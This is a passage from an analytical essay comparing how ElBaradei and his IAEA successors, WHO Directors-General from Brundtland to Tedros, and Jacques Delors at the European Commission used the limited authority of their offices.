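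Some Western officials also objected that ElBaradei wrote of "breaches" and never of "non-compliance", the term that would have sent the case to the Security Council. He answered that he had said Iran "cheated", and that how to respond was a political question for member states. This was a fair account of the agency's rules. The Board could have found Iran in non-compliance in 2003 from the facts in his report, but it did not do so until September 2005, largely because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a referral while the talks might still succeed.

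### The attempt to deny him a third term

ElBaradei's second term ended in late 2005, and he wanted a third. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, said ElBaradei should step aside. He cited a guideline from the ten largest contributors to international organizations that heads should serve only two terms. Powell admitted that organizations had ignored the guideline more often than not. ElBaradei's two predecessors had served for 20 and 16 years.

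The voting rule gave the United States a reasonable chance of blocking ElBaradei. He needed the support of two-thirds of the Board, so Washington could stop him by persuading 11 of the other 34 members, as Pomper explained in *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*. The United States also paid about a quarter of the agency's budget.

In December 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that the US government had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching the transcripts for grounds to remove him. Linzer's sources were unnamed American officials, and three who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Some officials thought he had shown bias by helping Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others thought the calls were normal diplomacy. The disclosure probably helped him. A European diplomat told *Dawn* that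 the affair "only reinforces ElBaradei".

The larger difficulty was that nobody would run against him. Washington's first choice, Australian foreign minister Alexander Downer, declined. Two Japanese diplomats also appear to have refused. Possible candidates from South Korea and Brazil were awkward because the agency was asking questions about nuclear work in both countries. A Western diplomat told Pomper it was a "chicken or egg" problem, since candidates could not gather support without declaring and would not declare without support. The deadline passed on 31 December with ElBaradei as the only candidate.

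Washington then had to ask governments to vote against him without offering another candidate. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*, American diplomats approached 15 countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, and all of them refused. The US government was also divided. Linzer described Bolton as eager to remove ElBaradei, while other officials thought the effort would be better spent persuading the Board to get tougher with Iran.

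ElBaradei's record on Iraq made the US campaign against him look like revenge, which made it harder for other governments to join. But his policy on Iran probably mattered at least as much. France and Germany were trying to negotiate with Iran and preferred a Director General who favoured negotiation. Developing countries were pleased that someone from a developing country held the post for the first time. ElBaradei could defy the United States, the agency's most powerful member, because enough other members supported him. In 2002, by contrast, the United States had won enough votes to force out the head of the chemical weapons organization.

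AFP (2005) reported that European officials asked Condoleezza Rice, Powell's successor, to settle the matter, and that she invited ElBaradei to Washington. They met on 9 June 2005. Four days later the Board recommended him by consensus, with American support, according to Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* (2005). Arms Control Wonk's *Washington Wavers on ElBaradei* (2005) had quoted unnamed officials as saying that the United States wanted him to be tougher on Iran in return. In the IAEA's transcript of his press conference, ElBaradei said that the United States had joined the consensus because an overwhelming majority of the Board wanted him to stay. If there was a bargain, the United States seems to have got little from it. That October he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

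### The 2007 work plan and the charge of diplomacy

In August 2007 ElBaradei's staff agreed a work plan with Iran. Iran would answer the agency's remaining questions about its past activities one subject at a time, and the agency would close each subject before they moved to the next. By then the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and had imposed sanctions when it refused. The work plan did not require suspension, so Iran could get credit for answering questions about the past while it continued to enrich uranium.

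Critics said ElBaradei was running his own foreign policy. In an editorial quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Unregulated Regulator*, the Washington Post accused him of acting as if he were independent of the Security Council and the Board. Shaul Mofaz, an Israeli minister, wanted him dismissed, according to The Japan Times' *Evidence on Iran doesn't seem to matter* (2007). The Middle East Forum's *ElBaradei's Real Agenda*, a hostile opinion piece, accused him of fighting his own technical experts to give Iran a cleaner record. But the agency did share its suspicions with governments. In February 2008 Olli Heinonen, its head of inspections, showed diplomats detailed material on suspected weapons studies.

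In a 2009 interview excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *MEB v. Lally Weymouth* (2009), ElBaradei was asked whether he had protected Iran to prevent an American attack. He called the idea a complete misunderstanding. He said the agency could not cross borders and open doors at will, as people imagined, and had pushed Iran as far as its limited authority allowed. He also argued that an agency would be finished if governments saw it as a broker for one country.

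Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control scholar who posted the excerpt, was not persuaded. He thought a Director General should say whether the agency could verify a country's declarations, whether there was undeclared nuclear material and whether the country was meeting its obligations. In his view, giving an opinion on whether Iran had a weapons programme was outside the job, and the public would take that opinion as a clean bill of health.

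Perkovich (2011) raises a more practical objection in *On the Future of Nuclear Diplomacy*, a review of ElBaradei's memoirs. ElBaradei believed that Iran would accept real limits if Washington agreed to a deal. But Hassan Rowhani, Iran's former chief negotiator, had said in 2005 that whenever Iran suspended one nuclear activity, it turned to another. While it paused enrichment at one site, it worked on converting uranium at a different one. Perkovich complains that ElBaradei had no answer to what should happen when a government refuses to comply.

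The job requires some diplomacy, because inspectors depend on the country they are inspecting to let them in. If ElBaradei made a mistake, it was letting governments see that he also wanted a particular outcome. In 2003 he asked the Council for time, arguing in part that it might avert a war, and he later argued publicly for compromise with Iran. Neither shows that he slanted a finding, but both gave governments that wanted a harder line a reason to discount what he told them, even when the evidence was good.

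### The same office under Amano and Grossi

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. Two months earlier, American diplomats in Vienna had reported in a cable that Amano described himself as firmly on the US side on every key strategic decision, including the handling of Iran. WikiLeaks released the cable in 2010. In November 2011 Amano published an annex on "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. It covered work on detonators, high-explosive tests, computer models of nuclear explosions and a missile payload. He judged the information credible overall and concluded that Iran had run a structured weapons programme before the end of 2003 and might have continued some of the work.

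Replacing ElBaradei with Amano seems to have changed the result. The agency had held much of the material for years, and in 2009 France publicly complained that ElBaradei was withholding an internal assessment of it. ElBaradei doubted that the documents were authentic, and the Niger affair had given him good reason to be careful with documents from governments. But the evidence had also grown by 2011, when the agency had information from more than ten countries and from its own inquiries. ElBaradei might have published something similar, but probably later and with more caveats. Lewis's objection to ElBaradei would also apply to Amano, since detonators and computer models are not nuclear material.

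Amano's later reports suggest that he did not simply serve Washington. In December 2015 he reported that Iran's weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and that there was no credible sign of such work after 2009. The Board then closed the inquiry, as that year's nuclear deal required. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Amano continued to report that Iran was keeping to its limits, a finding the US government did not welcome.

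Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who took over in December 2019 and stood for UN Secretary-General in 2026, has been a more visible negotiator than either of them. In September 2022 he led a team across the front line in Ukraine to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied, and left inspectors there. In its reports, the agency describes shelling and power cuts but usually does not say who fired. This has frustrated Ukraine but helped Grossi keep dealing with both governments. In October 2025, after the plant had gone about four weeks without outside electricity, he got both sides to observe local truces while engineers repaired the power lines.

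Grossi has had less success with Iran. In a May 2025 report he described past undeclared nuclear work at several sites, but said the agency had no credible indication of a current, secret weapons programme of that kind. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iranian officials accused Grossi of providing the pretext. Days later he told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. An attack of that size takes months to prepare, so different wording in his report would probably not have stopped it.

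Iran then suspended co-operation with the agency. A later report by Grossi, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), describes what followed. In September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Like ElBaradei's work plan, it was a bargain with the country under inspection. Iran ended it that November. A new war began in February 2026, and in September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

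In the same report, dated 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material. This is close to the reverse of ElBaradei's phrase from 2003. Both men were describing what they did not know, but ElBaradei's sentence sounds reassuring and Grossi's sounds alarming. Temperament may explain some of the difference, but inspectors' access explains more. In late 2003 Iran was opening every site the agency asked to see. Agency staff had made only one visit since June 2025, to the Bushehr power plant, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

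Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran rebuilding its damaged facilities, but he could not say where the uranium was. Iran's deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors may not return to the damaged sites until the war is permanently over and Iran's conditions are met.

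## Acting in health emergencies: the World Health Organization from SARS to COVID-19

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) has fewer formal powers than ElBaradei had. No treaty lets WHO staff enter a country without its consent. They learn of an outbreak from the government, or from a doctor, laboratory or newspaper that reports it first. The Director-General can then advise, warn and criticize. Member states supervise this work through the World Health Assembly, which meets once a year, and a smaller Executive Board.

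Gro Harlem Brundtland, Margaret Chan and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus each led the World Health Organization while a new disease was spreading across borders. Comparing them is a fair way to test the common account that Brundtland stood up to China and her successors gave way to governments. But the health regulations also changed between 2003 and 2020, the diseases behaved differently, and China became far more powerful.

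### Brundtland and SARS, 2003

Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, led WHO from 1998 to 2003. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a secretariat report to the Assembly, describes the early events. On 11 February 2003 China's health ministry told WHO of 305 cases and five deaths, and three days later said the outbreak was coming under control. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and travellers carried the disease to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

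On 12 March, after more than 40 hospital workers in Hanoi and Hong Kong had fallen ill, WHO issued a global alert, the first in ten years according to Time's *Outbreak in Asia*. It advised hospitals to isolate patients with similar symptoms and report them. By 15 March WHO knew of more than 150 cases, including a doctor flying home to Singapore from New York (Heymann 2003). That day it named the disease and issued emergency advice to travellers, and Brundtland called SARS a worldwide threat. David Heymann, who ran WHO's work on communicable diseases, later said there had been no time to speak to all governments or to WHO's advisory bodies. He had worried that the rest of the world would not agree.

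At the end of March WHO recommended screening air passengers leaving affected areas. On 2 April its notice *Severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) advised people to consider postponing non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong. According to CIDRAP's *WHO warns against travel to China as world SARS cases top 2,200*, WHO officials said they had never before given such advice about specific places because of an outbreak.

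Brundtland herself criticized China on 7 April, during a visit to New Delhi. She said that WHO's experts could have helped in Guangdong and that China should have let them in earlier. But VOA's *China's Cooperation on SARS is Improving, Says WHO* (2003) shows that she was more careful than her reputation suggests. China had already let a WHO team into Guangdong the week before, and she added that there was now "good collaboration". On 20 April the Chinese government acknowledged many more cases in Beijing and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. WHO's criticism probably contributed to this, as did Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon who had told journalists that the official figures were false.

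On 23 April WHO extended its travel advice to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. The SARS Commission's *WHO Travel Advisory*, part of an Ontario public inquiry's report, found that WHO had not consulted Canada and that the decision took Canadian officials completely by surprise. A WHO official told the inquiry that an email had gone to the federal government in advance, but the inquiry could not confirm this. WHO's criteria included at least 60 probable cases, spread in the community and the export of cases to other countries. Nobody had tested whether these were good reasons for advising against travel. Doctors in Toronto thought the outbreak was already fading.

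The Commission also blamed Canada, because Ontario and the federal government shared information so badly that WHO did not have an accurate picture of the situation in Toronto. Ontario's health minister flew to Geneva with experts to correct this, and on 29 April Brundtland announced that WHO was lifting the advice. She said the outbreak was smaller than it had been a week earlier, according to PBS NewsHour's *SARS-Related Travel Advisory for Toronto Lifted* (2003). The inquiry put Toronto's losses at 950 million dollars, but that estimate covers the whole outbreak, not just the week of the advice. It also found that the reversal created a false sense of safety. A second wave came to light in Toronto in late May.

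In June Brundtland told a conference in Malaysia that SARS had been "stopped dead in its tracks", and in July WHO announced that the last known chain of transmission had ended. WHO's final count was 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths. Nearly nine-tenths of the cases were in mainland China and Hong Kong.

WHO's report to the Assembly gave much of the credit to the alert of 15 March. Places that already had cases by then suffered the worst outbreaks. Almost every country that imported cases afterwards contained them, with the exception of what the report called "provinces in China", which for WHO included Taiwan, where there was a large outbreak. This pattern is good evidence that early warning helped. But SARS was also easier to contain than many diseases, because patients mostly infected others once they were visibly ill. Isolating the sick would have been much less effective against influenza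 or COVID-19.

### Acting without clear authority

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how governments and WHO deal with diseases that cross borders. The version in force in 2003 dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen explain in *WHO decides on the exception* that WHO could make recommendations only after the affected government had reported an outbreak. Governments that feared for their trade or prestige often did not report. WHO had no mandate to advise against travel to a named city, and by custom it did not criticize its members in public.

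WHO officials nevertheless cited the regulations as their authority for the Toronto decision. Heymann called the SARS response a "rollout" of how he hoped the regulations would work in the future. WHO was applying rules that governments had been discussing since the mid-1990s but had not yet adopted.

In *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), Kreuder-Sonnen finds no sign that any member state helped to design or authorize these measures. He argues that WHO was able to take them because powerful governments had no reason to object. The measures harmed China and Canada but made everyone else safer. In *China vs the WHO* (2019), he adds that WHO never openly claimed that global health should come before a state's sovereignty, but acted as if it should. Hammarskjöld usually told governments how he read his mandate and waited to see whether they would object, whereas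 WHO mostly acted first, which gave governments less to dispute.

In its report of 17 May, the secretariat asked the members to approve a draft resolution that expressed appreciation of WHO's leadership during the outbreak and mentioned the travel recommendations. On 28 May the Assembly adopted a resolution that, according to WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), confirmed WHO's authority to use unofficial reports and to investigate outbreaks on the spot. China did not resist this. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Premier Wu Yi Meets WHO Director-General* (2003) describes a meeting with Brundtland in Geneva at which Wu praised WHO's work.

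It is hard to say how much of this was due to Brundtland herself. Heymann's staff, who already had an electronic network for detecting outbreaks, tracked the disease and developed the measures. Most heads with the same staff would probably have issued the March alerts, but fewer would have named Toronto or criticized Beijing. Brundtland had spent years dealing with other heads of government, and she did not need anyone's vote because she had announced in August 2002 that she would not seek a second term.

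Her decision to send experts to Taiwan, which China keeps out of WHO, is a less certain example of her independence. In *Brundtland recalls WHO's defiance of China on Taiwan (update)* (Shih, 2018), she recalled sending them despite Chinese opposition because WHO's constitution made her responsible for global health. But Chinese officials said at the time that they had consented to the visit.

### The tobacco convention

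Brundtland's work on tobacco was slower and kept to the formal procedure. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, and these treaties bind the governments that ratify them. The Assembly did not use this power in WHO's first fifty years. In 1996 it asked the Director-General to begin work on a tobacco convention, but little happened until Brundtland took office in 1998 and made tobacco one of her two leading projects, along with malaria.

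In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO's director-general, appointed a committee of experts, led by the senior Swiss health official Thomas Zeltner, to find out whether cigarette companies had interfered with WHO. The committee could read executives' correspondence because lawsuits in the United States had recently forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. Its 2000 report described a long campaign to weaken WHO's work on tobacco. Companies had tried to get the budget for this work cut and to turn other UN agencies against it. They had paid supposedly independent scientists and journalists, and tried to discredit a study of second-hand smoke by WHO's cancer research agency. They had also tried to persuade developing countries that tobacco control was a concern of the rich world. The committee often could not tell how far these efforts had succeeded.

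The inquiry was a shrewd use of the office. Brundtland could start it without a vote, and it made the companies' arguments suspect just as governments were about to negotiate. The resulting convention requires its parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests.

Negotiations on the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control ran from 2000 to 2003. The United States, Germany and Japan wanted weaker obligations, while many African and Asian governments wanted strict ones. The final text calls for bans on tobacco advertising where national constitutions permit them, and for health warnings that cover at least 30 per cent of the pack. The Assembly adopted the convention unanimously on 21 May 2003. In a speech that week, Brundtland called on members to be proud of a historic day (UN News, *Global solidarity needed to fight diseases, WHO chief tells annual meeting*, 2003).

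Governments wrote the convention, and the idea for it was not hers. She contributed by assigning staff and money to a request that her predecessor had done little about. More than 180 parties have joined it, but the United States, which signed in 2004, has never ratified it.

### The 2005 regulations

SARS ended the long deadlock over the health regulations. WHO could point to a real disease and to measures that seemed to have worked, and Kreuder-Sonnen argues that this precedent persuaded all the members, some grudgingly, to accept the secretariat's approach. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) also trace the new rules partly to the secretariat's "unprecedented self-assertion" in 2003. The Assembly adopted the revised regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

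The revised regulations cover any disease or other health event that might spread internationally. Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible emergency. WHO may also use reports from other sources, but it must ask the government concerned to verify them. If that government refuses to co-operate and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

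The Director-General alone decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", but must first consult an Emergency Committee of outside experts and consider its advice, the scientific evidence and what the affected government says. The Director-General picks the committee's members, who should include at least one expert nominated by an affected country. The committee also advises on temporary recommendations to governments, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The Director-General can overrule the committee and the affected country, but governments can ignore the recommendations.

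The new rules gave later heads the legal authority Brundtland had lacked, but required steps she had been able to skip. They also made travel advice harder to give, because they require WHO to avoid unnecessary interference with traffic and trade. According to the Curaçao Chronicle's *WHO should change rules that led it to oppose travel restrictions*, Brundtland said in 2020 that many countries negotiating the text had been determined to avoid travel restrictions. Some had feared that the threat of restrictions would make governments hide outbreaks. By then she thought the rules needed reform.

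### Chan and the influenza pandemic of 2009

Margaret Chan had been Hong Kong's director of health during SARS, when WHO advised people not to go there. China nominated her to lead WHO, and she took office in January 2007. In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, "swine flu", spread through Mexico and the United States. Chan convened the first Emergency Committee and on its advice declared the first emergency under the new regulations on 25 April.

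The harder decision was whether to call the outbreak a pandemic. WHO used a separate six-phase scale for influenza, based on where the virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people. Phase 6, a pandemic, required sustained community spread in at least two WHO regions. Chan raised the level to phase 5 on 29 April. At the Assembly in May, Britain, Japan and other governments urged her not to go further without considering severity, since most cases were mild. A declaration might cause panic, and some governments had contracts committing them to buy vaccine once WHO announced phase 6.

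Many epidemiologists thought the virus had met the definition of a pandemic by late May, but Chan waited until 11 June to declare one, after consulting the worst-affected governments and her committee. She described it as moderate in severity. WHO had by then counted nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries, and 144 deaths.

The pandemic was milder than many governments had feared, and they were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that makers of antiviral drugs had paid experts who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic influenza. WHO had not published these ties. It had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure, so outsiders could not check their interests. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of a serious lack of transparency.

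An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, reviewed WHO's handling of the 2009 flu pandemic and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing by WHO, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticized WHO for keeping the membership of its Emergency Committee secret throughout the pandemic, for having no good measure of severity, and for responding poorly to reasonable criticism. It also warned that the world was not prepared for a severe pandemic, and proposed a $100 million emergency fund.

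In 2009 Chan deferred to governments only in part. She let them delay her for perhaps two or three weeks, but then declared a pandemic, as WHO's published definition required, although several of them had asked her not to. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen stress the opposite danger, that a head with a secret committee could push governments into spending large sums and answer to nobody for it. Chan did defer to her experts, following the committee's advice on each emergency she declared.

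The word fits Chan's handling of Ebola better. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called it out of control. Internal documents that the Associated Press later published show that senior WHO officials worried the affected governments would see an emergency declaration as hostile. Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 deaths. In *The Art of Collective Response in Global Health Governance*, Koenig finds the contrast with the 2003 SARS response striking, since WHO's own scale called for similar international efforts in both epidemics.

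Chan's caution was only one reason for the delay. WHO had cut its outbreak staff after a budget shortfall. Its regional office for Africa handled the early response, and because African governments elect that office's director, Chan could not choose or easily replace that person. The criticism of 2009 may also have made her reluctant to raise another alarm that might look excessive.

### Tedros and COVID-19

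Tedros, as he prefers to be known, had been Ethiopia's health minister and then its foreign minister before he took over WHO in July 2017. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China picked up a public notice about pneumonia cases in the city of Wuhan. The next day, WHO asked China to verify the reports. The regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours, but China did not reply until 3 January, when it reported 44 cases. WHO published its first technical notice on 5 January and advised against restrictions on travel or trade.

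Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai released one without official permission. On 14 January the WHO repeated in a tweet China's preliminary finding that there was "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. The same day, Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO epidemiologist, told reporters that limited transmission was possible. China confirmed transmission between people on 20 January.

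Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January. Its members were divided, and he asked them to meet again the next day, when China closed off Wuhan. They were still divided, and he did not declare an emergency. On 28 January he met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. He called the committee back on 30 January. Nearly all of its members now favoured declaring an emergency, and he did so that evening, when there were more than 7,800 confirmed cases, 98 of them outside China. He also said that China was setting a new standard for responding to outbreaks, and he again opposed restrictions on travel and trade.

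WHO staff did not share this admiration in private. In June 2020 the Associated Press published extracts from recordings of WHO meetings in early January. In them, Van Kerkhove complained that China was giving WHO very little information. Another official said that WHO was getting data minutes before Chinese state television broadcast it. Michael Ryan, head of the emergencies programme, feared a repeat of 2003 and wanted to press Beijing harder.

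Tedros's defenders say he had to be polite to get any cooperation from China, because a public quarrel might have left WHO with no information from the only country with many patients. There is some evidence for this. Soon after the Beijing visit, China agreed to admit an international mission, which arrived in mid-February and published useful findings on how the disease spread and how severe it was. But it was a joint mission with Chinese officials, and only a few of its members visited Wuhan, briefly.

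This defence justifies Tedros's silence better than his praise. Tedros could have thanked China for its co-operation without calling its response a model for others, and he could have said publicly that WHO was still waiting for data. Governments that heard only the praise had less reason to doubt China's early figures. Brundtland also withheld criticism until her team was in Guangdong, but then she said the delay had been a mistake.

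The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the Assembly had requested, reported in May 2021. Its leaders were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel concluded that Tedros could have declared an emergency by 22 January. It blamed the regulations for much of the delay, because they favoured confirmation over precaution and discouraged travel measures. It also said that most governments had wasted the month after the declaration, February 2020, waiting to see what would happen. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information on outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. It also proposed a single seven-year term for the Director-General, so that the head would not have to campaign for re-election.

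The panel's finding about February suggests that declaring an emergency eight days earlier would have changed little, because governments that ignored the alarm on 30 January would probably have ignored it on 22 January too. The tweet of 14 January may have done more harm, since it made human-to-human transmission seem unlikely when nobody yet knew.

Tedros later became more critical of China. In March 2021 he said that investigators who had gone to Wuhan to study the origin of the virus had struggled to get raw data, and in July he called on China to be more open. Lawrence Gostin, an American scholar of health law, told the South China Morning Post (2021) that the July comments were the most public condemnation of a member state by a Director-General since Brundtland's in 2003. Gostin thought Tedros had lost patience with China, but he also pointed to pressure from Western governments and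 to the election due the following year. Tedros won that election unopposed in May 2022.

### Mpox: overriding the committee

In the spring of 2022, mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, began to spread in countries where it had rarely appeared, mainly among men who have sex with men. The Emergency Committee advised in June that the outbreak was not yet an international emergency. Tedros reconvened the committee on 21 July. Nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Opponents pointed out that few people had died and that the disease was largely confined to one group, and some feared that a declaration would increase stigma.

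Tedros declared mpox an emergency on 23 July 2022. WHO had counted more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and he said the disease was spreading in new ways that scientists did not understand well enough. No Director-General had declared an emergency without the emergency committee's support before. The regulations allowed it, but Chan had never used this power.

His decision is hard to reconcile with the view that Tedros was simply a weak head. In July 2022 he did not wait for a divided committee, as he had in January 2020. He may have learned from criticism of the earlier delay, but mpox was also a much easier case. No powerful government was trying to hide it or stop the declaration, and some of the worst-affected countries were in Europe and North America, where health agencies were already sharing data. Tedros had also won a second and last term in May, so, like Brundtland in 2003, he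 no longer needed anyone's vote. That freedom may matter as much as courage in such decisions. In August 2024 he declared a second mpox emergency after a new strain had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and this time the committee agreed with him.

### New powers and the American withdrawal

Governments amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The head may now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for a disease that threatens to overwhelm health systems in many countries. WHO still cannot investigate without a government's consent. The pandemic agreement that the Assembly adopted in May 2025 states that it gives the secretariat no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. It is not yet in force. Rich and developing countries disagree about an annex on sharing virus samples and the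 vaccines that companies make from them. NDTV's *Global Health Alert* reported in May 2026 that negotiations would probably run for another year.

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments and considers itself to have left WHO. President Donald Trump first gave notice in July 2020, but his successor, Joe Biden, cancelled it. Trump gave notice again on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and his government treated the withdrawal as complete a year later. WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after one year's notice if it had paid what it owed. According to NDTV, it still owed about 260 million dollars for 2024 and 2025, and WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal. Diplomats preferred to leave it unclear whether the United States was still a member.

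Tedros's praise of China gave Trump one of his arguments. Defending the US withdrawal from WHO in May 2026, Trump said that the organization had been "totally wrong" about COVID-19, as Güldoğan reported in *Trump defends US hantavirus response, WHO withdrawal* (2026). He also complained that the United States had paid $500 million a year and China only $39 million. A Director-General more critical of China would not have resolved the complaint about payments. Trump himself had publicly thanked China for its transparency on 24 January 2020, six days before Tedros's emergency declaration, so blunter language from WHO probably would not have kept the United States in.

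The loss of American money has reduced what any head can do. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), WHO cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, from 5.3 to 4.2 billion dollars, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. Internal documents showed 2,371 departures from a staff of 9,401 at the start of 2025. China promised an extra 500 million dollars over five years in May 2025, but Newtalk found no record of any payment 17 months later. Tedros said in April 2026 that WHO was stable again. Surie Moon, a Geneva researcher quoted by NDTV, agreed that it had raised most of the money it needed for the next two years but called the situation fragile.

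Tedros's second term ends in August 2027. Sassmannshausen reported in *As WHO Nominations For Next Director-General Close, Six Contenders Emerge* (2026) that six people were publicly in the running to succeed him when nominations closed in September 2026. WHO's official list in October had seven, whose backgrounds are given in Qazinform's *WHO names candidates for director-general*. Hans Kluge of Belgium and Hanan Balkhy of Saudi Arabia run WHO's regional offices for Europe and the Eastern Mediterranean, and María Neira of Spain led WHO's work on the environment and climate. Budi Gunadi Sadikin is Indonesia's health minister, and Hanan Al-Kuwari held the same post in Qatar. China nominated Li Song, a former health official, and Botswana nominated Gevorg Tamamyan, an Armenian cancer specialist.

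The Executive Board will cut the list of candidates to five early in 2027, interview them and nominate up to three. According to Yeni Safak's *Seven candidates nominated for WHO director-general*, the Assembly will choose one of the nominees in May, and the winner will take office on 16 August 2027.

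## Setting the agenda of governments: Delors at the European Commission

Unlike a WHO recommendation, a European Union law binds governments, and their own courts have to apply it. Governments can usually pass such a law only if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has proposed it. The Commission's president can therefore put draft binding laws before governments, which Hammarskjöld, ElBaradei and Brundtland could not do.

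Jacques Delors, a former French finance minister, was president of the Commission from January 1985 to January 1995. In that decade the member states agreed to create a single market and a single currency. Many historians and colleagues give Delors much of the credit for both, but Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, thinks he deserves little.

### The power to propose

The EU was still the European Community when Delors took office. Governments nominated its commissioners, who decided jointly what to propose. National ministers voted on the proposals in the Council of Ministers. Presidents and prime ministers met separately, as the European Council, to set the general direction and settle the hardest disputes.

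The right to propose laws gives little power if every government must agree, because the least willing government then decides how far a law can go. The Commission's right to propose gave it more power under qualified majority voting, in which larger countries had more votes and a proposal needed roughly 70 per cent of the total. Ministers could pass a Commission proposal with that majority, but they had to be unanimous to amend it against the Commission's wishes.

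Suppose ministers are deciding how strict a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 (no rule, as at present) to 10. The government whose votes will complete the majority wants a 4, but would accept a 7 because 7 is closer to 4 than 0 is. If the Commission wants a strict rule, it can propose a 7 and win, as long as at least one government likes strict rules enough to block an amendment. The Commission could also wait for a better moment or withdraw a proposal that ministers were weakening.

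None of this applied when governments changed the Community's treaties. The Commission had no vote in those negotiations, and every government had a veto. Delors's two largest projects needed treaty changes, so he had to rely on persuasion.

### From three failed ideas to the single market

The Community had abolished tariffs between its members by the end of the 1960s, but border checks, national product standards and public contracts reserved for local firms still divided their markets. Growth was weak and unemployment was rising. Delors (2012) recalled in *The Single Market, Cornerstone of the EU* that the previous Commission, under Gaston Thorn, had submitted about fifteen interesting plans to deepen the market. Governments adopted none of them, because each needed unanimity.

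Delors toured the capitals of the ten member states in 1984, before taking office. He suggested a common currency, a common defence or a reform of the institutions, but none of the three had every government's support. He then asked the governments why they did not create a genuine single market, and reminded them that their countries had lost 1.5 million jobs in five years. All ten agreed to the idea.

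In CVCE's *Transcription of the interview with Jacques Delors* (2009), Delors said he had known that governments would not accept his first three ideas, which makes the tour sound like a planned manoeuvre. Moravcsik, in *A New Statecraft?* (1999), writes that Delors's preferred projects had failed, and that he came round slowly to the single market and kept promoting monetary co-operation for nearly a year. Delors's conduct fits Moravcsik's account better. He seems to have postponed the single currency rather than abandoned it.

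Ballor's *Market Making as Crisis Management* describes how Delors gave the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, a stake in the plan for the internal market. Thatcher insisted that her nominee, Arthur Cockfield, take charge of the internal market, partly to limit Delors's other ambitions. Delors agreed, made Cockfield a vice-president and put him in charge of nearly every related subject, from company law to taxation. Cockfield could then draft proposals quickly without bargaining with other commissioners.

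Cockfield's White Paper of June 1985 listed 279 measures for removing physical, technical and fiscal barriers to trade. The deadline was 31 December 1992, which gave the Commission two four-year terms. Few of the ideas were new. An official told Moravcsik that Cockfield had found most of them in "the desk drawers of Commission officials". But putting them in a single list let each government see something it wanted. Britain gained freer trade in services, France looser plant-health rules for its exporters, and Germany and the Benelux countries simpler customs forms. The deadline also made it obvious when governments were falling behind.

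Earlier Commissions had tried to write one detailed European standard for each product. The White Paper relied more on mutual recognition, the principle that a country should normally admit goods that can legally be sold in another member state. The Community's court had already applied this principle in 1979, when it stopped Germany from excluding a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol.

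### Changing the voting rule

The heads of government accepted the White Paper at their Milan summit in June 1985. But the Community had been harmonizing only a handful of national laws a year, and it could not pass the paper's nearly 300 measures in seven years if each government kept its veto.

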